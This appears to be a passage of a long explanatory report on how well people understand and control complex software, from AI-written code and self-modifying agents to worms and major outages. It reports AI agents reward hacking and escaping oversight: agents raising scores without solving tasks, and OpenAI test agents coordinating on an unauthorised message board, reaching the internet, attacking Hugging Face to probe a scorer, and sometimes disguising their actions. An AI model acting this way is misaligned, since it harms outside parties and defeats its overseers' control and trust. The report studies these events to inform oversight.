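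The comparison with hand-coders is harder to interpret because the hand-coders had met only 42 percent of the requirements when time ran out, so they probably had less code to search. A few of the figures are also inconsistent. For example, the repair counts give a chi-squared statistic (a standard check on whether a difference could be due to chance) of about 12.7, but the paper reports 13.8. The difference between 16 repairs and 6 is still large, but it needs independent replication.

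Sankaranarayanan also proposes a formula for the debt, *E* = *U* − *C*, where *U* is the average test score of the apps and *C* is the percentage of people who repaired the fault. This gives 92.4 − 23.1 = 69.3 for unrestricted AI, 27.6 for the gate, and −4 for coding by hand. These numbers give a rough ranking, but they don't measure how much understanding is missing, because the formula subtracts a percentage of people from a test score. If the planted fault had been easier to repair, *C* would have risen and the debt would have fallen, even though nobody understood their code any better.

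Professional programmers have proposed similar gates. One that Tavantzis and colleagues collected is an agent that quizzes developers about generated code and won't let them commit it until they can explain it. Others would require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before release. An experienced engineer who has to pass 40 quizzes a day may learn to satisfy the grader instead of studying the code, or ask another AI for the answers. Teams might do better to reserve the gate for code that handles payments or deletes data.

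### What programmers say about their own understanding

Experiments last an hour or two and test people one at a time, whereas Storey's term "cognitive debt" describes a team losing its shared understanding of its software over months. She distinguishes it from technical debt, which is in the code, and from intent debt, which is the loss of any written record of a system's goals and the reasons for its design. OkHttp's developers had little intent debt over ALPN because they had written down their reasons, but the project could still build up cognitive debt if nobody read them.

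Other researchers use "cognitive debt" to mean a decline in a person's own thinking, as Kosmyna and colleagues did in a 2025 study of people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. A team losing track of its own system is a different problem and needs different evidence and remedies. This can happen even to excellent programmers, and retraining them wouldn't help. A weak programmer may still know one old system very well.

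Researchers studying teams over longer periods have so far relied mainly on what programmers say and write. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build coding agents. Nearly all of them also use agents in their own work. One had submitted about 100,000 lines of code in six months without writing any of them. Another said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had begun to give up reading them.

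The interviewees also found the code itself hard to follow. Agents tended to add new conditions to long functions instead of reorganising them, and sometimes left the old version of a function beside the new one, so readers had to understand both. A person who writes code by hand has some incentive to simplify it, since they will have to work through it next time, but an agent can keep adding to it.

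Lyu and colleagues found that teams often took on cognitive debt knowingly, although many accounts describe it as building up unnoticed. The teams accepted code they couldn't explain because it worked and they had deadlines to meet. One interviewee knew there was "a landmine in the AI-generated code" and felt there was no choice but to carry on. Warnings and training would do little for this person, who needed more time or a smaller workload. A laboratory experiment would probably never reveal this behavior, because its participants have no customers or managers waiting.

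When a bug appears in code that nobody understands, some teams ask an AI agent to find and fix it, then rerun their tests. Lyu and colleagues surveyed 80 other people who build agents, and 54 percent rated this practice effective, the lowest rating of the 12 practices in the survey. About 67 percent approved of keeping the specifications and tests and regenerating the code whenever necessary. Neither practice restores anyone's understanding of the current program, though the second requires somebody to know what the program is supposed to do.

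Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought they learned less deeply from AI than from reading, research and trial and error. In 12 of 13 reports, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, but they still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and architecture. AI may therefore be replacing conversations about how code works, while many conversations about the reasons behind it continue. Those are probably more valuable, but senior engineers who answer fewer small questions also have fewer chances to notice that a junior colleague is lost.

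Diaries kept during a project depend less on memory than accounts given afterwards. Oertel and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Ahmad examined 621 student diaries and identified several ways the debt builds up, such as accepting code as a black box. Students can usually abandon their short projects at the end of term, so their diaries can show how the debt begins but rarely its effects years later.

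Researchers can use self-reports to find motives and problems that nobody had thought to test, but not to establish how common these are or whether AI caused them. Fifteen of Lyu's 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, and all of them build agents for a living. The articles that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed aren't fully independent, because many were responses to a widely read post that Storey published in February 2026. The number of articles peaked the following month. Thirty engineers who recognise their own team in the same post are weaker evidence of a problem than 30 who noticed it separately.

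People are also imperfect judges of what they understand. In Oertel's experiment, participants who rated their understanding of a program higher found errors faster, so the ratings were informative. But 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings said they understood their hand-written and AI-assisted programs equally well, while the participants as a group found fewer errors in the AI-assisted ones. One participant cited the unseen program as an example of human-written code being easier to follow, although an AI had generated that program too.

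### "Nobody ever understood the whole system"

Sceptics reply that this problem is not new. Programmers have always used libraries they hadn't read and copied code they only half understood, and the low truck factors of popular projects suggest that only a few people understood their code well, long before coding agents. Tavantzis and colleagues accept much of this, as did some of the practitioners they reviewed, one of whom called cognitive debt a human problem that AI amplifies.

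The reply is right about individuals, but a gap in one programmer's understanding matters only when nobody else can fill it. A company that uses OkHttp doesn't need to understand how it works, because OkHttp's developers do, and any serious bug would show up in many other programs. The company's AI-written billing code may have no other users, and perhaps nobody has ever understood it. When a colleague wrote such code, at least one person had usually worked out how it was meant to function, and others could ask for a while.

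The team can still ask an AI to explain the code. This may work well for questions about what the code does and how, and better models should make it more reliable. Questions about why the code was designed a certain way are harder, because the reason may have existed only in a conversation that ended months ago. One of Lyu's interviewees made the same point about human-written code, where developers pass on some of the knowledge needed to change it by word of mouth, and an agent can't retrieve what nobody wrote down. If the agent gives a plausible reason anyway, the team may be worse off than if it had reported that it couldn't find one.

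Another interviewee compared AI to the compiler. When compilers were new, programmers distrusted them and wanted to check the machine code, but most eventually stopped. The comparison is apt in that programmers gave up understanding one level of their programs and gained far more than they lost. But they could do this because the source code still specified exactly what the program should do, and the compiler translated it by fixed rules. A request in ordinary English leaves many decisions to the agent. Lyu and colleagues also found that an agent's behaviour can change when the company that supplies its model updates it, even if the team using the agent changes nothing. A team that keeps only its prompts therefore can't count on getting the same program back, whereas it could recompile a ten-year-old source file with the same compiler.

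How much this matters depends on whether the small gaps in these experiments grow with the size of the software. Some of Oertel's participants saw little difference for a task of a few lines but expected one to appear quickly in anything larger. They may be right, because a larger program gives people more to remember and more reasons to skip reading the code. But a team has colleagues, documents and months to learn, none of which the participants had. A proper test would follow teams that maintain similar systems with and without agents for a year or so, then take the agents away and see whether the members of each team, working together, could repair a fault.

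## Experiments with programs that copy or rewrite themselves

The code in those experiments stayed where the programmers had put it. Other programs copy themselves to other machines, and some change their own code. People may still be able to understand these programs, because spreading, changing and being incomprehensible are separate properties. For example, a program can spread through a building even if its programmers wrote every line of it, and the person who made a circuit may not understand it even if it never leaves the workbench.

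### The worm at Xerox

In the late 1970s, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had more than 100 desktop computers called Altos on one network. Cox explains in *Worms and Distributed Computations* (2008) that an Alto could hold only one program in memory at a time, so people tended to close their programs before going home. The machines then sat idle all night. John Shoch, an engineer working on his doctorate, wanted about 100 of them to send data at once so that he could measure how the network performed. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Computer Viruses Can Be Healthy for Innovation*, he wrote a program to find idle machines and load his test onto them, which saved him hours of doing it by hand.

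*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes programs that copied themselves between Alto computers on a network. Shoch and Hupp took the name "worm" from a program in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Their worm consisted of segments, which were copies of one program running on different Altos. To find another machine, a segment went through the network's addresses in order and checked whether each computer was free. When it found a free computer, the segment requested a restart and sent that computer a copy of the program. A segment could not force a restart, and the worms contained no code for writing to a disk, so they couldn't damage anybody's files.

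The segments kept a computation running by regularly sending one another their status. If a segment stopped reporting for long enough, the others treated it as failed and assigned one machine to find a replacement. A user could therefore reclaim an Alto at any time by restarting it, and the worm would continue on other machines. But every segment reported to every other, so a worm with *n* segments sent *n*(*n* − 1) messages in each round, or 6 for three segments and 9,900 for 100. Many worms had only three or four segments, and larger jobs could use several small worms together. One worm displayed a cartoon on screens around the building each morning, and another kept a list of wake-up calls and telephoned people at the right time.

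One night in 1978, the researchers left a small worm running as a test and went home. In the morning they found dozens of crashed Altos. If somebody restarted one, it ran normally for a moment, then the worm loaded itself and the machine crashed again. Some segments of the worm were still running, but nobody knew where in the large building they were, and some of the machines were behind locked doors.

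Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and built in an emergency command. They used a separate program to send a message telling every segment to stop, whatever else it was doing. The worm stopped, leaving 100 crashed Altos around the building. Nobody could restart them over the network, so people had to go to each one.

They never established the cause. Their best guess was that one copy had been corrupted while being sent between machines, so that it crashed every computer it reached. Each crash would have left the worm still a segment short, so it would have kept looking for another computer. If they were right, the rule meant to keep the computation running also spread the crashes.

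The researchers could stop the worm without understanding what had gone wrong, but only because the surviving segments still responded to the command. If the corruption had affected the few lines of code that handled that command, they might have had to search the building or disconnect the network.

They did find other ways in which a worm could grow too large. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and somebody briefly disconnects the middle. Neither segment can distinguish a broken cable from a failed partner, so each correctly follows its rule and starts a replacement. When the cable is reconnected, there are two worms instead of one.

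Shoch and Hupp considered controlling growth the biggest problem with worms. They made the segments exchange and check more information, and a segment that repeatedly received nothing from the others would shut itself down, on the assumption that the fault was its own. They also wrote a separate program, the "worm watcher", which monitored the network, kept a log, and could shrink or stop any worm that exceeded set limits. After the test period the worms ran without trouble until somebody deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

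### One number wrong

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. He wanted it to spread widely without attracting attention, so it checked whether each computer was already running a copy. An administrator could have kept the worm out by making a computer falsely report that it was. To prevent this, Morris programmed the worm to install another copy anyway one time in seven.

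According to the appeal court's judgment in *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris underestimated how often copies of his program would check each computer for an existing copy. Copies piled up until machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. At a rate of one extra copy for every seven contacts, a computer contacted seven times a day gains about one copy a day, which may go unnoticed until somebody restarts the machine. A computer contacted 700 times a day gains about 100. The extra copies also contact other computers, so the number of contacts keeps rising.

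Morris and a friend then sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late. At Xerox, the stop command had got through because the network was still working.

Morris wrote his worm himself, and it didn't rewrite itself as it spread. He misjudged how thousands of copies would behave together, which he could have learned only by calculating it or by testing the worm on a closed network first. Rereading the code would probably not have helped much.

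### Unconnected parts that mattered

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that nobody designed. Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, used 100 cells of a type of chip whose connections and functions can be set by software. The settings for those cells took up 1,800 bits.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock to time the waves. Thompson provided none, although each cell responds within a few billionths of a second and the waves last tens of thousands of times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

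His computer began with 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of sound, and scored the setting by how much its average output differed between the tones. The best setting went into the next generation unchanged. The computer made the other 49 by combining or copying settings, favoring those with high scores, and changing two or three bits in each. Testing one setting took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 took at least two weeks.

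The best of the first 50 circuits produced 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had disappeared.

Thompson then tried to work out which cells mattered. He ruled out about half of them by tracing every wired path that led to the output. Next, a program froze cells at a constant value one at a time, and left each one frozen if the circuit still worked. This reduced the circuit to 32 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he froze them. Freezing one of them made it perform much worse, although that cell's output wasn't connected to anything. He suggested that these cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic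 effects, but he couldn't say which.

Engineers who later probed the circuit found that it seemed completely inactive during each pulse of sound, yet responded correctly to the pulse's length within 200 billionths of a second of its end. They could describe parts of the circuit as ordinary logic, but some of its workings remained unknown.

Human designers build circuits out of modules, much as programmers build software. Thompson's procedure scored only the output, so a circuit that relied on electrical leakage between neighbouring parts could score as well as one that used the proper wiring. Hidden links in a large software system are usually accidents that its engineers would like to remove, but the circuit Thompson's procedure produced relied partly on them and worked less well when they were removed.

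Thompson could still learn a lot about when the circuit worked. It was reliable across the roughly 10°C range of laboratory temperatures during the experiment, but its output began to flicker when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. When he moved the best design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, and 100 more generations of selection restored it. An overseer could use such results to decide when to trust the circuit without knowing how it worked, but couldn't use them to predict how it would behave under conditions that nobody had thought to test.

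### Programs that began as random bytes

Unlike Thompson, who chose the task and the score, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues set no task in *Computational Life* (2024), but they still obtained programs that copied themselves.

In the main experiment, researchers filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, such as "copy a byte" or "move one place along". In each round, the computer paired the strings at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a program and cut it in two again. A program could overwrite itself or its partner while it ran. The computer also made occasional random changes, but it never scored or selected programs.

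In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected these takeovers by compressing the whole collection, because random bytes hardly compress and thousands of copies of one program compress very well. In one run, they also gave each byte a label that was copied along with it. They used the labels to trace the copies back to the string where the first self-copying program had appeared after about 2,350 rounds.

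The researchers could also read an individual program and explain it completely, even though these programs spread and changed without a human author. One was a short loop that copied a byte to the partner string, moved to the next position and repeated. It copied itself in reverse order, but the copy was identical because the program read the same in both directions.

The researchers couldn't explain in general which programming languages would produce self-copying programs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared even after billions of executions. When the researchers added one they had written by hand, it often took over, so such programs could survive there once they existed. The shortest one they managed to write was 60 bytes long, and they suspect programs of this length are too unlikely to arise by chance.

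They also argued that self-copying programs arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another. Takeovers were about as common without random changes, and very rare in the first 128 rounds, which suggested that self-copying programs hadn't been there from the start. Two members of the team later helped revise this explanation. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a new test that ran a single program repeatedly beside random partners and checked whether it still copied itself. The test could detect the first self-copying program even if it soon died out.

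When programs interacted, the first self-copying program appeared after about 5 million tests on average. Random generation took about 29 million tests with entirely random strings, but only about 450,000 with strings in which about half the bytes were instructions. This comparison somewhat favours random generation, because people chose the mixture of bytes and each new string replaced all 64 bytes at once. But changing a few bytes at a time could also beat the interacting programs if the mixture was suitable. Knierim and colleagues concluded that interaction isn't an unusually good way to find self-copying programs, although these programs need it to spread.

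The original team could have replayed every step of every run, and few engineers will ever have such complete records of their own systems. Even with a complete log, people have to know which event to look for. The team's explanation needed revising because they had measured when self-copying programs took over rather than when the first one appeared.

### Proof before every change

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would change itself only when it could prove that the change was worthwhile. He called it a Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work involved formulas that refer to themselves.

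*Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that starts with a formal description of its hardware, its own code and a goal, expressed as a quantity to increase. One part of the program searches for possible rewrites and for proofs that they would help. A proof must show that a rewrite is better than the current code, and that making it now is better than continuing to search for another. If a rewrite would gain 5 points and the program could prove that more searching would lead to a gain of 20, it wouldn't make that rewrite.

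A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of itself. A later summary, *2006* (2007), says that these rewrites can even destroy the part that searches for proofs. The machine could therefore remove its own safeguard, provided it had first proved that doing so served its goal.

Apart from the general limits of proof, an agent's behavior is also hard to formalize. Suppose a coding agent considers giving itself a tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the agent's language model responds to it, and nobody can write that down as a set of axioms. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) concluded that proving the benefit of most changes is impossible in practice, so they tested the changes instead.

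### Tests instead of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, an agent diagnoses its failures and edits its own code, and the procedure tests the new version on programming tasks. It first uses 10 tasks to check that the new agent can still edit code, then gives more tasks to agents that do well. Every agent that can still edit code goes into an archive, even if its score has fallen.

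The procedure uses the scores to choose which agent to modify next. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working descendants it already has, so the procedure doesn't keep choosing the highest-scoring agent. The best agent's lineage included two versions that scored worse than their parents, and a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded both.

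After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python projects, compared with 20 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues also tried having the original agent make all the edits, and the gains soon tapered off. When they kept only the latest version instead of an archive, one bad edit made later improvements harder.

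The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout the SWE-bench run, so the gains came from changes to the software around it. Most of these changes seem useful beyond that model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent.

### What people can read in the record

People can follow all of this in a record of the edits and of which agent descended from which. At first, for example, an agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. One agent replaced this with a command that swaps one passage for another and refuses if the passage is missing or appears more than once. A programmer can understand this edit and see why it might help, since an agent that changes one line no longer has to reproduce the rest of the file. Many of the later agents in the archive descend from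 the one that made this edit.

But the record doesn't show why some changes worked better than others. Several agents tried to give themselves more precise editing tools, and their scores differed greatly depending on how they built them. The difference probably came from how the language model used each tool, and the model is the part of the agent that people understand least.

There was also unusually little to read. The run produced 80 agents in about two weeks, or fewer than six a day, so a careful person could have read every edit. If the edits had come as fast as they did when Claude translated Bun, that person would have fallen behind within minutes.

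Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access. They report no sign of harmful behaviour, but warn that repeated self-modification could make agents' logic more complex and harder for people to oversee. In a separate experiment, they found that agents sometimes raised their score without solving the problem it was meant to measure, and did so more often when they could see how the score worked.

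The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its agents' code but, unlike the Xerox worm, doesn't spread to other computers. Its agents can't alter the rules for selecting agents or maintaining the archive. These fixed rules give people a consistent way to judge the changes, but only if the tests measure what they care about.

### The successors of 2026

Newer systems have relaxed some of these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. A reviewer would then have to work out why the procedure changed as well as what it produced. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. Someone who inspected the agent before the task may not have seen the tools it went on to use.

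Other successors look for better edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by how well its descendants perform, since a mediocre agent may be a good starting point for others. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent learn from its attempts at several tasks at once, or from how an agent in another line of descent tackled the same task. This uses more of the information in the archive but makes an edit's origins harder to trace. To find out why an agent made a change, a reviewer may have to read the logs of several attempts, including some by agents that aren't its ancestors.

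Reported scores have risen quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine as solving 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7 percent) and the Mendel Gödel Machine as solving 47 of the same 60 (78.3 percent). But the systems used different language models, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the gain came from better self-modification. A fair comparison would give every system the same model, the same tasks and the same amount of computing.

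At least one newer system, AIDE², which the same paper describes, is also designed to make its score harder to game. It keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation that is hidden from the agent. This gives people a reason to trust the score a little more, but it doesn't help them understand the rewritten code.

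## Failures that engineers could not at first explain

The researchers at Xerox stopped their worm with one command and never found out why it had crashed so many computers. When a company's software fails in public, its engineers have more to lose, and they also usually have to stop the damage before they understand it. A full explanation can take days or months longer.

### An unused function at Knight Capital

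In 2012, the stockbroker Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight wrote new code for the router because the New York Stock Exchange was starting a new trading programme on 1 August. Knight's staff believed they had installed this code on all eight of the router's servers. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock market regulator, found that a technician had missed one server and nobody had checked the work.

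The eighth server still had the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer's order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag started the new function on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which now sent orders indefinitely.

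Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes that morning. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but it didn't pass this to the router. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to an order. Several sources fed this account, so the staff couldn't quickly tell which one was responsible. Their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

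The engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. The new code was an obvious possible cause, so they removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse, because orders were still arriving with the flag, and the old code on those servers then ran Power Peg too.

Reverting to the previous version doesn't restore the conditions that made the old code safe, though it is usually a sensible first step. Knight's old version was harmless only while no order carried the flag, and orders had begun to carry it that morning. To foresee the danger, the staff would have needed to know why the flag existed and what Knight had done to Power Peg in 2005. They could have disconnected the router from the market without this knowledge, but the SEC found that Knight had no procedure specifying when to do so.

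From about 8:01 a.m., before any damage occurred, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These e-mails were the best clue to the problem, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

The SEC published its explanation on 16 October 2013, fourteen and a half months after the failure. The SEC didn't say there when Knight's engineers found the cause, and they may have found it much sooner. The explanation depends on a difference between the eighth server and the other seven, and on a change made to the code seven years before the failure, neither of which would have appeared on the staff's trading screens.

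### A market crash with no single culprit

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 index of US shares. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes, the firm used a program that sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This method relies on the assumption that heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers.

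The assumption fails if traders are mostly trading the same contracts back and forth. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast-trading firms then resell contracts to one another until the volume reaches 40,000, the program follows its instructions and sells 3,600, even though no new buyer has arrived.

The sale also came at a bad time. Bart Chilton, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, stressed that there was "no one culprit". In *Crash Cart* (2010), he explained that bad economic news from Europe had made investors nervous all day, and buyers were already becoming scarce when the sale began. Traders who profit from price differences between markets then spread the disruption from futures to shares within minutes. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, then partly recovered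 to end the day 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

The futures stopped falling after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in them for five seconds. Their prices steadied when trading resumed. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, but most had recovered within about 15 minutes of the pause.

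It took far longer to work out what had happened. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) appeared 12 days after the crash. The final report followed on 30 September, almost five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). No single firm's records could have explained the crash, so the regulators' staff had to combine trading data from many firms. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* notes that they also examined the full lists of waiting orders for selected shares to see how some shares had come to trade at absurd prices.

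The Chicago Mercantile Exchange objected to the report, saying that the firm had sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders, but researchers still disagree about how much his orders affected the market that afternoon.

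This disagreement is partly about facts, such as how strongly other traders reacted to Sarao's orders, and partly about what counts as a cause. If the crash required a nervous market, a large seller and fast traders who withdrew together, removing any one of them might have prevented it, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about which one to blame.

### An out-of-date plan at Amazon

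Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and databases to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, programs in its Northern Virginia region couldn't find DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the automated system that maintains the database's entries in DNS, the internet's address book.

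DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records that need frequent updates. One program generates plans for these updates, and three independent copies of another program carry them out. AWS had designed this system to keep working through a wide variety of faults. Before a copy starts applying a plan, it checks that the plan is newer than the one already in use.

That night, one copy was unusually slow. While it worked through an old plan, a second copy applied a much newer one. The slow copy then reached the database's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one, because its check was too old to detect the difference. Meanwhile, the second copy was deleting out-of-date plans, including the one the slow copy had just applied. This removed every address for the database in that region and left all three copies unable to apply another plan. Programmers call this a race condition,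 a fault that appears only when programs happen to act in an unlucky order.

The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers had located it in the DNS records by 12:38 a.m. They had to intervene by hand because the automation couldn't repair the records. By 1:15 they had restored some important internal tools, which allowed the rest of the recovery to proceed. All the records were back by 2:25, just over two and a half hours after the failure began.

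But other systems didn't recover with the database. The program that manages AWS's physical servers has to keep renewing a kind of lease on each one. Thousands of leases can lapse during an outage, and when the program tried to renew them all, it worked so slowly that renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several measures and succeeded after 4:14 by limiting new work and restarting selected machines.

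Later that morning, an automatic health check began removing working equipment from service because it was testing new machines before their network connections were ready. Engineers brought the equipment back by switching off part of this automation at 9:36. AWS gives 2:20 p.m. as the end of the event, about fourteen and a half hours after it began, although it didn't finish restoring some customers' data warehouses until early the next morning.

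AWS explained the failure quickly, and people were discussing its account on 23 October in a forum thread titled *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in US-East-1 Region* (2025). The explanation depended on the order in which the two programs had acted. Each step was reasonable by itself, so someone who read the code of only one program could easily have missed the fault. AWS switched off both programs worldwide until it could fix them.

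### OpenAI's search for its own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company believed it had isolated the agents from one another and from the open internet. It had also switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

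OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this earlier. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a test whose agents were using an improvised message board. As OpenAI (2026) acknowledges in its technical report, the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. After a related outage, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling that outage didn't know about the message board or understand how much the communication mattered.

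*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a reconstruction in which Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that its attacker took between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face itself detected and contained the attack. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

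OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, and five and a half hours later its staff began to stop the tests. They still had no reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and that one of OpenAI's server names had turned up in its investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the attacker by comparing what they had found.

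Knowing that the agents were behind the attack didn't explain why they had carried it out. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) concluded that they had been trying to steal the test's solutions. Five weeks later, METR found that they seemed mainly to have been trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had a way to get the correct answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

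This difference matters for prevention. Protecting the answers more carefully, as a company might if it thought its agents wanted them, would have done little to stop agents that already had them. Reducing the number of impossible tasks seems more useful, since OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

METR's findings have limits too. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised what it was doing, though only on a small scale. They couldn't explain why many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation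 would also trace the behaviour back to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

### Time to stop and time to explain

| Failure | Time until stopped | Time until explained |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | About 45 minutes | 14½ months until the SEC's order; Knight may have known much sooner |
| US stock market, 2010 | Minutes | 12 days until the preliminary report, almost 5 months until the final one; still disputed |
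| AWS, 2025 | About 2½ hours for the database records, 14½ hours for the whole event | 50 minutes to locate the fault, within 4 days for a public account |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | About 4½ days for the attack on Hugging Face, over 10 days until OpenAI began stopping its tests | 11 days to identify the attacker, about 7 weeks until the detailed reports |

The times for OpenAI's agents are measured from the first action that Hugging Face recovered. The dates in the last column mostly record when somebody published an explanation, and engineers may have understood the failure weeks earlier. Lawyers and settlement talks can delay publication.

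The people who stopped the damage generally had only a partial explanation. AWS's engineers knew which records were wrong before they repaired them, but they did not need to know how three programs had deleted them. OpenAI began stopping its tests before it knew that the agents had attacked another company.

AWS, which owned all the programs and had their records, explained its failure fastest. Explanations took longer when the evidence was split between two companies, and months when it was spread across an entire market. Four cases can't establish a rule, but access to records plausibly matters as much as the complexity of the software.

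Knight's router was stopped after a short time, but it still did serious damage of the kind Wiener had worried about. The market was tightly coupled, so one firm's bad trades quickly changed the prices that others paid.

### What published accounts leave out

These four failures aren't typical. AWS promises a public account only when a problem affects customers broadly and significantly, for example by disabling a large share of its infrastructure in a region. This excludes minor faults, whether an engineer fixes them quickly or nobody ever explains them. Published cases therefore can't show how often engineers lose control.

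The people who publish the accounts also have interests in them. AWS wrote its own account, and Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could remove confidential information from its report. METR says it disclosed any removal that was important to its conclusions. It also admits that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings.

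Hindsight can also make a failure look more predictable than it was. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them an outcome. Those people thought the outcome had been more likely all along than people who weren't told it. Anyone reading about Knight already knows that the 97 e-mails mattered, but its staff had to notice them among everything else they received that morning.

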